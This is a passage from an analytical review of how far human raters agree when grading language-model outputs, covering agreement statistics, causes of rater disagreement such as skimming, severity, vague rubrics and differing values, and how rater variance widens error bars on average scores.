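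Most of the average grades were close to 4, so there was little variation for the annotators to agree on. Mohsin also calculated alpha separately for each model, which leaves out any differences between the models. For conciseness, alpha never exceeded 0.05, so the annotators hardly agreed on which of a model's answers were long-winded. But all five gave Gemini the lowest average for conciseness and DeepSeek the highest, although one had DeepSeek tied with GPT-4, and the separate alphas don't reflect that agreement.

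The annotators did not even agree on how the models ranked for clarity. Three put GPT-4 first or joint first, one put Gemini first, and one had Claude and Gemini tied, so these grades do not show which model writes most clearly.

The annotators may also have given each model one grade per report, although Mohsin describes every answer as a separately rated item. Each model answered ten questions on each of 21 reports, and almost all the annotators' averages are multiples of 1/21 (allowing for rounding), which suggests one grade for each set of ten answers. A single grade evens out the differences between those answers, which would lower alpha further.

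Averaged over the five models, alpha was 0.08 for relevance, 0.04 for factual accuracy, and 0.02 for both clarity and completeness. These small differences hardly support Mohsin's suggestion that the annotators agreed more on relevance and factual accuracy than on clarity and completeness because facts give them something to check. Rating factual accuracy also takes judgment, because an annotator who gives a whole answer 4 out of 5 has to decide how much each mistake matters.

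Creative writing can be just as hard to grade. For the machine-assembled stories that Pham and colleagues studied, kappa was close to zero even for relevance to the prompt, and nearly all the grades were again favourable.

### Choosing the better of two

Many researchers ask raters which of two outputs they prefer, so that raters don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this with real professional tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and film editing. Experts from the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked a set of unlabelled work products, one of them by a human professional. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and three experts graded each model output.

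For each output, an expert's verdict counts as 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts with verdicts H1 and H2 is then:

agreement = 1 − |H1 − H2|

Two identical verdicts score 1, two opposite preferences score 0, and a tie paired with a preference scores 0.5. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8% over all pairs. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5, whose agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%.

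These percentages include agreement by chance. If two experts ignored the work and picked verdicts at random with the same odds, their agreement would average at least 50%, whatever the odds were. Corrected for chance, the human figure could therefore be at most (0.708 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha "less directly applicable" because the verdicts are ordered, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle ordered verdicts.

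The correction also makes the automated grader look somewhat worse. Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as only 5% below the experts. The experts are 20.8 points above the chance level of 50%, while the automated grader is about 15.7 points above it, or three quarters of the experts' margin.

The experts were experienced professionals who spent an hour on each comparison, but their agreement was only 70.8%. One reason is that they had to weigh correctness, style, formatting and relevance against one another. Two accountants might disagree, for example, about whether a good layout makes up for a small mistake in a spreadsheet. Another reason is that the best models' work had become hard to separate from a human professional's. Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the study, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Agreement was higher for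 weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's and was seldom preferred.

Comparisons can work much better when the difference in quality is large. Nagl describes JudgmentBench, in which practising attorneys judged model answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. When they scored answers with a rubric, the correlation was only 0.15, and agreement between the rubric raters was a moderate 0.44.

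The 0.91 measures how well the attorneys recovered the intended order, not how often they agreed with one another. Nagl also notes that the three levels differed in every respect at once, with the better answer better at everything. Real answers, like the work products in GDPval, tend to have different strengths, so which one a rater prefers depends on what the rater cares about. JudgmentBench is good evidence that people can see a clear difference more easily than they can score it, but it doesn't show that they would agree about two good answers.

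### Nine raters who almost always agreed

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports much more consistent ratings. Nine people scored 300 model answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1.

The 0.996 is for the mean of all nine raters, but a standard formula converts it to a single-rater figure. If M is the reliability of the mean of k raters, then:

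reliability of one rater = M ÷ (k − (k − 1) × M)

With M = 0.996 and k = 9, the single-rater figure is about 0.965, so averaging accounts for very little of Tiwari's result. Averaging matters much more for the 17 law professors, whose figure rises from 0.58 for a single rater to 0.96 for the group's average.

The answers themselves are a better explanation. Tiwari generated them with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Half of the answers were no longer than 77 characters, and the longest was 365. The questions were split equally among factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, instruction following and writing. A rater can tell almost at once that a one-line sum is wrong or that a sentence makes no sense. If a few answers were right and many were nonsense, quality also varied widely, which raises any reliability coefficient. A scale from 0 to 100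 gives raters plenty of room to record such differences.

Even so, the agreement is surprisingly high. The scale had 101 values, which left plenty of room to disagree, and 60 of the answers were responses to writing tasks, which have no answer key. Yet a single-rater ICC of 0.965 means that differences between raters and noise made up less than 4% of the variance. If the quality of the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, different raters' scores for the same answer would have a standard deviation of only about 5 points. In the most extreme case possible, with half of the answers worth 0 and half worth 100, it would still be below 10. By comparison, the physicians in the German study disagreed on 16% of answers, although they had only two categories and an answer key.

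Tiwari states that the raters worked independently and did not see the automated scores, but does not say who they were, how they were trained or what guidance they had on using the scale. The paper also does not break their agreement down by type of question, so it is hard to tell how much came from easy items and how much from a shared way of scoring. The study shows that raters can agree almost unanimously on short answers from a weak model, but that is not a reason to expect the same for a page of advice from a current model.

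### Reading the figures side by side

| Study | What the raters judged | Raters | Scale | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Calculations from laboratory reports | 3 physicians | Met or not met | Kappa, each against the others | 0.92 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Applying a medical rule to a patient | 3 physicians | Met or not met | Kappa, each against the others | 0.62 |
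| Philipp and colleagues | Correctness of short clinical answers | 10 physicians | Correct or incorrect | Kappa, mean of all pairs | 0.61 |
| Buckley and colleagues | Lists of possible diagnoses | At least 2 physicians per answer | 0 to 5 | Weighted kappa | 0.68 |
| Buckley and colleagues | Written diagnostic reasoning | At least 2 physicians per answer | 0 to 19 | Weighted kappa | 0.92 |
| Legal Research Bench, in Nagl | Criteria for legal research | 3 attorneys | Yes or no | Kappa between attorneys | 0.64 |
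| Thai bar-exam study, in Nagl | Legal essays | 3 examiners | Eight tiers | Alpha | 0.36 |
| Mohsin | Clarity of financial answers | 5 annotators | 1 to 5 | Alpha, separately for each model | −0.07 to 0.11 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which work product is better | 3 professionals per output | Win, tie or loss | Agreement, not corrected for chance | 70.8% |
| Tiwari | Quality of very short answers | 9 people | 0 to 100 | ICC for the mean of nine | 0.996 |

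The last column can't be used to rank these studies because they measured agreement in different ways. The German physicians' kappa rises from 0.61 to 0.71 if each physician is compared with the majority of the other nine instead of with one colleague at a time. This held-out rater baseline is higher because a majority varies less than a single rater. Zhao and colleagues used a comparison of this kind, so their 0.62 for evidence application may reflect more disagreement than the German 0.61. Averaging the ratings makes an even larger difference. If the German physicians' alpha of 0.60 is treated as the reliability of one rater, the mean of all ten would have a reliability of about 0.94, much closer to Tiwari's result.

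Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies, because the raters and most of the design stay the same. Most within-study comparisons show lower agreement when raters had to decide more of the standard for themselves. Zhao and colleagues' physicians agreed more on calculations than on applying evidence, the German physicians agreed more on correctness than on difficulty, and the Thai examiners agreed more where the regulation was explicit. The experts who graded AstraZeneca's drug-discovery assistant agreed far more on completeness than on relevancy or structure.

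In this pattern, agreement depends on how much judgment a criterion requires, not on how technical the subject is. Doctors can agree closely on a 19-point reasoning rubric, while annotators can fail to agree on whether a paragraph is clear. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either, since most of the low and middling figures come from physicians, lawyers and other professionals.

Agreement also depends on the strength of the model. The GDPval experts agreed most about the weakest models, and the German physicians' raw agreement was highest for the two models that were usually wrong. Researchers who measure agreement on a weak model's outputs should therefore measure it again before using the same raters to compare strong models.

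## Why do raters disagree, and which causes can be removed?

Raters disagree partly because they make mistakes. They skim, read a vague rubric in different ways, or give a 3 to a text they would have given a 4 yesterday. Researchers can reduce these problems, sometimes with little effort. But raters also disagree because they want different things from a text, and training can remove that disagreement only by getting some of them to grade against their own judgment.

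### Crowdworkers and English teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) encountered several of these causes at once in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. Mechanical Turk is an Amazon website where people do small tasks for small payments, and many researchers hired raters there. Of 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used it to grade open-ended text, 14 did not report the number of raters and 32 did not report the raters' qualifications.

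Karpinska and colleagues took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum for short fiction, each with a story by a human user. They had GPT-2, a 2019 model, write stories for the same prompts. Three crowdworkers graded each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. GPT-2's stories soon strayed from the prompt and were often incoherent, so the human stories should have scored much higher in a sound evaluation.

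| Raters and method | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, separate tasks | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, separate tasks | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the top row come from running the same task on three days, with new but equally qualified workers each time. Average relevance for the human stories was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Anyone who saw only the third day's grades would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt about as well as people did. Agreement on grammar also varied, with alphas of 0.21, −0.03 and 0.18 on the three days.

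Many of the workers had hardly read the stories. The website's timings didn't show this, because workers opened several tasks at once and left them running. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between submissions, and found that one worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story had a true median of 13 seconds. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median was under 40 seconds, and this share ranged from 20% to 72% between experiments. (The paper's introduction describes the 42% as a share of workers, but the analysis counts ratings.)

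Removing the fast workers made a large difference, raising the second day's coherence rating for human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' rating. Stricter entry requirements barely helped, because researchers seldom reject work, so almost every worker has a high approval rate.

Showing workers the human story and GPT-2's story together widened the gap in relevance to 0.79 points but did not improve agreement among the workers. Alpha for the relevance of GPT-2's stories was 0.10 when workers saw them alone and 0.06 when they saw both. The human story gave every worker a similar idea of what a good answer looked like, which made the averages more valid even though individual grades stayed just as noisy.

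The three English teachers rated the human stories above GPT-2's without seeing the two sets together. They did not agree closely with each other either, except on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, where alpha was 0.54. Three more teachers, hired through a freelance website, also rated the human stories higher and agreed with each other somewhat more. Teachers cost little more than crowdworkers, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144.

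The study gives good reason to measure reading time and to distrust a single batch of crowdworkers. Its advice to use human text as an anchor is less useful now, because human text is no longer sure to be better than a model's. Readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) preferred the models' writing to that of expert human writers. Skimming is still a concern, and the 2025 study excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison.

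### Grading the same work twice

Careful raters can also disagree with themselves. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, tested this with 28 computer science students, most of whom had never graded before. Each graded two batches of 20 Java programs by first-year students. They graded correctness, elegance, readability and documentation on a 14-step scale from A++ to F. The second batch included a copy of one program from the first, and 22 of the graders did not notice.

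When a person graded the same program twice, the two grades differed by an average of 1.79 steps for correctness and 1.25 to 1.57 steps for the other qualities. Only one of the 22 graders gave the copy the same four grades as the original. In interviews, 24 of the 28 graders said they had graded consistently, so a rater's own impression is a weak check on consistency.

Different graders agreed even less, with alpha averaging 0.22 for correctness and less than 0.1 for each of the other qualities. Alpha was low partly because about 90% of the grades were B− or better. The three graders with at least a year's experience were more consistent with themselves, but experience did not make graders agree more with one another. Three people are thin evidence, but practice may plausibly give each grader a settled standard without giving them all the same one.

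Other studies have also found that people change their own ratings. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. Ratings at either end of the scale change less than those in the middle.

Having a second rater grade everything costs about the same as having the first rater grade everything twice. Both average out this noise, but the second rater also averages out some of the first rater's severity and personal taste. Repeat gradings by the same rater are therefore more useful on a small sample, to measure how much of the disagreement is noise.

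### Strict and lenient raters

Differences in severity are easy to detect if several people grade the same items. Four raters in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) graded how far chatbots recognised that a user was becoming delusional. One rater averaged 2.47, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between this rater and the others, but at least 0.91 among the other three. The researchers used the median of the four grades, which limits the influence of one unusual rater.

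In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined for the third round and marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Exact agreement was 39% in that round and 66% over the whole study. A majority vote would nearly always match the two returning annotators, but they had worked together before, so their agreement does not prove that the newcomer was wrong.

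Exam boards often correct for severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people's ratings of summaries:

log (probability of grade c + 1 ÷ probability of grade c) = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold between the two grades

Suppose an average rater is twice as likely to give a certain summary a 5 as a 4. For a rater whose severity is one unit higher, the odds of a 5 rather than a 4 fall from 2 to about 0.74, so a 4 becomes more likely. The model estimates all these quantities together and then calculates the grade each summary would have received from an average rater. This only works if the raters' assignments overlap. If every rater grades different summaries, there is no way to determine whether low grades come from a strict rater or from poor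 summaries.

The correction also assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that a rater's severity may depend on whose work they grade and may change over a series of ratings. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) advises monitoring raters for drift. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating poor model fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept, rather than adjusting the model until it fits. For example, a rater who is strict only about empathy may define it differently from the other raters.

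### Vague criteria

Yu and colleagues hoped that better rubrics and training would reduce the variance in SKILL-MIX grading. The programming study shows how a weak rubric can lead graders to disagree. Its lowest correctness grade was fairly clear, covering programs that often behaved incorrectly or violated "significant details" of the task. The D and C grades were vaguer, with a D meaning that "some tasks are incomplete" and a C that "minor details" were violated. Graders were most consistent about the worst programs and least consistent about those in the middle of the scale.

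One program completed the required tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Four graders gave it D, C−, B+ and A+ for correctness. The two stricter graders penalised the extra windows, while the two more lenient ones focused on the optional features. The rubric did not explain how to weigh a visible bug against extra work. Another program received two Fs, an A and an A+. The researchers had accidentally added files that stopped it from compiling, and the grades apparently differed because some graders had not followed the instruction to delete them.

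*RubricBench* (2026) tested rubric quality in a small controlled experiment. Two experienced annotators chose the better of two outputs in 100 cases, once with human-written rubrics and once with rubrics from Google's Gemini. They picked the benchmark's preferred output 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. Guessing would give about 50%, so a bad rubric can reduce competent raters to nearly chance accuracy. The experiment may overstate the benefit of the human rubrics, because they and the preferred answers may reflect the same standard. *ReportLogic* (2026) also uses model-written rubrics, but its annotators check each one before applying it and send back any that are unusable.

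Raters also seem to agree more when they judge one thing at a time. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators with PhD-level training marked single criteria for research reports as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Kappa was 0.84 over 3,695 judgments, before a third annotator settled the disagreements. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators gave each Korean answer an overall score from 1 to 5. They had a detailed rubric, a reference answer worth 5 and half an hour of training, yet two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time. In 17.1% of cases, their scores were more than two points apart. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of splitting the task, but in the Korean study a rubric and short training were not enough to make raters agree consistently.

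Splitting a judgment into smaller ones has limits. Elangovan and colleagues recommend breaking a text into single facts to check its accuracy or completeness, but point out that this can't be done for coherence, which depends on how the parts fit together. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), on grading language learners' essays, cites research in which raters agreed better on one overall score than on separate scores for fine-grained qualities. Separate scores probably help when each has a checkable answer, but may not when each is still a vague impression.

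### Training, comparison and discussion

The evidence for training comes mostly from education. Messer and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies that found rubrics can make grading more reliable if they are specific to the topic, divide the work into separate qualities, and come with example answers or rater training. Messer and colleagues also describe an engineering course where tutors first graded two sample assignments against set criteria, which reduced the variation between tutors.

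Practice seems to be important in training. The teachers in Karpinska's study said they needed to grade 10 to 20 stories before their standards settled, whereas most of the crowdworkers graded only one or two. A shared reference may also help, but it doesn't remove differences in taste. Four experts in *EvolvR* (2025) had to use an existing collection of graded stories as their reference. Their average scores for the models correlated above 0.91, but the researchers still saw subjectivity in the scores for individual stories.

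Another remedy is to have raters compare outputs instead of scoring them. Elangovan and colleagues cite evidence that people choose between two texts more consistently than they rate them, and the attorneys in JudgmentBench recovered the intended order of quality far better by comparing answers than by scoring them. Comparison removes the effect of differences in severity, because a strict rater is strict about both texts. It doesn't help when a rater has no strong opinion, or when raters disagree about whether accuracy matters more than style, which was part of the problem in GDPval.

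Discussion resolves many disagreements. Karpinska and colleagues had two of their three teachers discuss 60 stories on which the teachers had disagreed most. The two first regraded the stories without seeing their old grades, and in about 20% of cases one of them gave a different grade than before because of a simple lapse. Some other disagreements arose because one teacher had missed a reference, or because the story used slang that was ungrammatical but fitting. After talking, they agreed on 80% of the stories. The remaining disagreements came from differences in how strict the teachers were.

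This is encouraging, but consensus after discussion doesn't show that the grading is reliable. One teacher may have persuaded the other or simply been more insistent, and a different pair might have settled on different grades. A study that adjudicates disagreements should also publish the level of agreement before discussion, as DRBench Pro does.

### Lack of expertise

Expertise matters most when a criterion has a technical meaning. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with trained experts on 21 components of empathy from four sets of conversations. Agreement between the two groups (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21. Adding more crowdworkers would not have fixed this, because averaging reduces random differences between raters but not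 a leniency that most of them share.

Experts are the right standard for judging whether a chatbot uses techniques that a counsellor would recognise, and by that standard the crowdworkers were wrong. But the crowdworkers' reactions are more relevant if the study is about whether ordinary users feel understood.

### Fluent and confident text

A confident tone can mislead raters without making them disagree. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who looked for errors. The researchers then carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

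| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per tone, so the differences they found between tones are uncertain. They also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain easily.

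In an earlier experiment in the same paper, when one answer belonged to a different prompt, crowdworkers gave it the lower rating more than 97% of the time, so inattention is not an obvious explanation either. The instructions also told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but checking takes effort, and raters have less reason to check an answer that sounds confident.

Crowdworkers correctly marked the mismatched answers down for irrelevance, but they also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, which don't depend on the prompt. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities. Asking for more scores per answer won't remove it, because one bad impression can lower all of them.

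If all the raters trust confident text to the same degree, they will agree on wrong grades. So when several raters agree that a text has few errors, that is weak evidence of accuracy unless they looked up the facts. Elangovan and colleagues recommend checking one claim at a time, which at least makes skipped checks obvious. They found that in 9 of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, raters instead scored factual correctness and completeness on a general impression scale.

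### Raters who consult a language model

Help from a language model can also make raters agree more without making them more accurate. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers who labelled themes in community conversations, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. Five people labelled each passage, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

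The suggestions did not save time. In the main set of conversations, people averaged 54 seconds per passage without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though those with suggestions also had to rate them. People with suggestions felt more confident and adopted many of the suggested labels, which shifted the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. The models appeared significantly more accurate when scored against these assisted labels.

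Assisted grades are therefore a poor check on an automated grader, because some of the agreement comes from raters copying a model. For other uses, the effect of assistance depends on which disagreements it removes. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of labelling events in videos, notes that higher agreement can mean less arbitrary variation in where people mark the start of an event, or a loss of meaningful differences in what they think happened, so it measures the two separately.

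Raters may also use a language model without permission. The 2025 study of readers' preferences required written reasons for each choice and screened them for AI-generated text. Without such a check, agreement may be inflated because several raters used the same chatbot.

### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that training can't remove all disagreement. After practising and discussing their differences for 90 minutes, three certified psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They used eight five-point scales with written descriptions. The single-rater ICC was still only 0.09 to 0.30.

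The largest gap was on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response stated the limits of what a chatbot can do. Psychiatrist A averaged 3.82 and psychiatrist C averaged 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A had given a 4.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained their priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed it if not. B cared most about whether it would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help. C emphasised the patient's culture and had the most demanding standards. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error, and that averaging the grades produces a compromise none of the psychiatrists would endorse.

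The steady gap between A and C is not random noise, but the rest of the conclusion needs more evidence. The interviews took place after the grading, so the psychiatrists may have come up with some of their explanations after giving the grades. The study had only one psychiatrist per philosophy, so it can't distinguish differences between philosophies from differences between three individuals. A rater who gives nearly everything a 2 may also have read the scale differently. A check after the first 20 responses would have revealed this, and the psychiatrists could then have discussed whether they disagreed about chatbots or about the meaning of a 2.

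Some of the statistics also make the disagreement look worse than it was. Alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high when the others scored low. But a constant gap in severity can make alpha negative even if the raters agree on the order of the responses. On average, grades were only about half a point from the three-rater mean, so the low ICCs may partly reflect responses of similar quality. Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scales inconsistently. They interpret C's average of 4.73 for severity of harm as a sign that C saw more danger, but they describe 5 as the best score in their methods.

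### Is disagreement a mistake?

Many researchers treat low agreement as a fault in the study, which makes sense when the guidelines are vague. Elangovan and colleagues advise having experts try out the guidelines independently and revising them if agreement is low. Their example is the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which doesn't specify whether a toy dog or half a dog counts. Nobody has deep convictions about this, so a rule can resolve the disagreement.

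Others object that a text can deserve more than one grade. Amidei, Piwek and Willis argued in *Agreement is Overrated* (2019) that people vary so much in how they use language that low agreement alone shouldn't discredit an evaluation. They suggested reporting correlations between raters alongside agreement. Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences that come from real disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers. Plank argues that researchers lose information when they reduce these differences to one supposedly correct label.

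Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) combine the two positions in one model in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They trace variation in grades to three sources: real differences in interpretation, errors such as lapses of attention, and forcing raters to choose one option when they consider several reasonable. Suppose ten raters all think a joke could fairly count as either toxic or not. If they must answer yes or no to whether it is toxic and half choose each, they appear deeply divided, although they hold the same view. If nearly all of them say yes when in doubt, they appear almost unanimous. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable.

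It is unclear how often raters disagree because they are forced to choose a single label. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let people choose more than one label when judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They chose only one in 83% of responses, though different people often chose different labels. Most of the variation on that task came from people who each had a clear opinion but disagreed with one another.

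A rater with a clear opinion can still be wrong. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 natural language inference items already known to cause disagreement and explained their labels. They later judged whether their own and one another's explanations made sense. In this second round, annotators considered some of their own labels wrong on 188 items (37.6%) and rejected some of their colleagues' labels on 258 (51.6%). Some items still had more than one accepted label. Disagreement therefore comes partly from error and partly from defensible differences in reading, and a researcher who sees only the original labels can't tell which is which.

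### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

Repeat grading is the simplest way to separate the two. Suppose the variance in a set of grades adds up to 1 and has three parts: differences between items that all raters recognise (I), each rater's lasting opinions about particular items (P), and noise that changes from one grading to the next (N). Then:

correlation between two raters = I

correlation between one rater's two gradings = I + P

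N is whatever is left over. A constant difference in severity doesn't appear, because it doesn't affect correlations.

In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), the correlation was about 0.67 between annotators and 0.79 between one annotator's judgments five months apart. That makes P about 0.12 and N about 0.21, so nearly two thirds of the disagreement was noise. The experts who graded AstraZeneca's drug-discovery assistant had weighted kappas of 0.69 with themselves and 0.59 with one another, which suggests that about three quarters of their disagreement was noise. These are rough estimates, since the formulas don't strictly apply to rank correlations or kappa, but they suggest that not all disagreement comes from differences in values.

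Disagreement can also come mainly from lasting differences of opinion between raters. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar pairs of model responses were. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reversed order, their ratings never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. But alpha between annotators was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. This suggests that each annotator had a stable idea of similarity that the others did not fully share. The comparison isn't quite fair, because coming within a point is much easier than agreeing exactly.

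A rater can misread a criterion the same way every time, so a stable opinion isn't necessarily a legitimate one. Comparing several raters provides better evidence than one rater's consistency. A researcher can have perhaps 20 people grade the same items, subtract each item's average and each rater's severity, and look for raters whose remaining differences are similar. If the same raters agree with one another again on new items, the disagreement isn't just noise. Asking them for their reasons then helps show whether they misread the rubric or value different things.

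| Pattern in the grades | Likely cause | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's own grades change on a second grading | Noise | More raters per item |
| One rater is lower by a similar amount on everything | Severity | The same raters for every system, or a statistical correction |
| A rater changes a grade after hearing someone's reason | An oversight or a misread criterion | Clearer criteria and discussion |
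| The same raters side together on new items, even after discussion | Different values or taste | Separate results for each group |

Researchers can also remove disagreement caused by different values if they write a rule that settles the question. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much better on boundaries if the rubric had awarded a point whenever a response said it did not come from a clinician and named somewhere to get help. That rule would be reasonable and easy to apply, but the scores would measure whether chatbots include those two statements, and psychiatrist C might still think that nearly all of them handle boundaries badly.

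## When does rater variance make an average score uninformative?

Good rubrics and training reduce disagreement between raters but seldom remove it. How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on how researchers want to use the average. Grades that are too imprecise to show how good a system is can still be precise enough to show that it is better than another one.

### How precise is an average?

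The intraclass correlation splits each grade into an overall average, the item's quality, the rater's severity and noise, which includes a rater's particular liking for one item. The same split shows how precise an average is. If K raters all grade the same N items, then:

variance of the average = item variance ÷ N + severity variance ÷ K + noise variance ÷ (N × K)

The square root of this is the standard error, roughly how far the study's average is likely to be from the average that unlimited items and raters would give. The two averages are within two standard errors of each other about 95% of the time.

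The severity term doesn't contain N, so grading more items doesn't reduce it. A strict rater takes about the same amount off every item. If three raters happen to be 0.1 too strict on average, their average grade will be 0.1 too low however many items they grade. Only adding raters can help, because strict and lenient raters then tend to cancel out.

Suppose grades run from 0 to 1, and the variances are 0.04 for items, 0.01 for severity and 0.05 for noise. The reliability of a single rater's grade is then 0.04 ÷ 0.10, or 0.40.

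| Items | Raters | Variance from items | From severity | From noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.060 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.0000 | 0.058 |
| 200 | 12 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.110 |

With 200 items and three raters, differences in rater severity account for 92% of the variance in the average grade. If that average is 0.70, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.82. Grading ten times as many items would barely narrow this range, but using four times as many raters would nearly halve the standard error.

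The last row matches the SKILL-MIX human test in size, but its variances are invented. The main problem here is that five texts provide little information about a system, however carefully people grade them. Even 50 raters would only reduce the standard error from 0.11 to 0.09.

### Error bars that leave out the raters

Researchers often calculate the standard error from how much the items' average grades vary. This misses the effect of rater severity, because a strict panel lowers every item's average by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. In the example with 200 items and three raters, this method gives a standard error of 0.017 instead of 0.060, so researchers would report 0.70 ± 0.03 when they should report 0.70 ± 0.12.

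Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a similar problem with automated graders. When a study used a single grader and calculated its uncertainty by resampling only the items, the intervals for the difference between two systems were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, and the same algebra applies to human graders.

Including severity is hard because three raters provide very little information about how much raters vary. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated grades from three language models, where the estimated severity variance was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A study with three human raters would have the same difficulty. If it has to estimate severity from its own grades, the 95% interval should extend about four standard errors each way rather than two, which in the example means ± 0.24. It is better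 to take the severity variance from an earlier study with many similar raters, if there is one.

Severity counts as error only if the raters represent a wider group. If the same three examiners will grade every system an organisation ever tests, and the organisation wants to measure their opinion in particular, the smaller figure of 0.017 is correct. Kishore makes the same distinction for a fixed panel of models, and warns that the higher reliability applies only to that panel's judgments. Most published evaluations need to generalise beyond their own raters. Readers of a medical benchmark, for example, want to know what physicians in general think of an answer.

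### Why a comparison can be more precise than a score

Now suppose that two systems answer the same 200 prompts and the same three raters grade both sets of answers. A strict rater lowers both averages equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. A hard prompt also lowers both averages. If both effects cancel completely, only noise is left:

variance of the difference = 2 × noise variance ÷ (N × K)

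With the same variances as before, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. A gap of 0.05 between the systems would be nearly four standard errors, which is strong evidence that one is better, even though each system's own average is uncertain by 0.12 in either direction. Data too weak to support an absolute score may therefore still be good enough to rank the systems. If each system had its own prompts and its own three raters, nothing would cancel, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.085.

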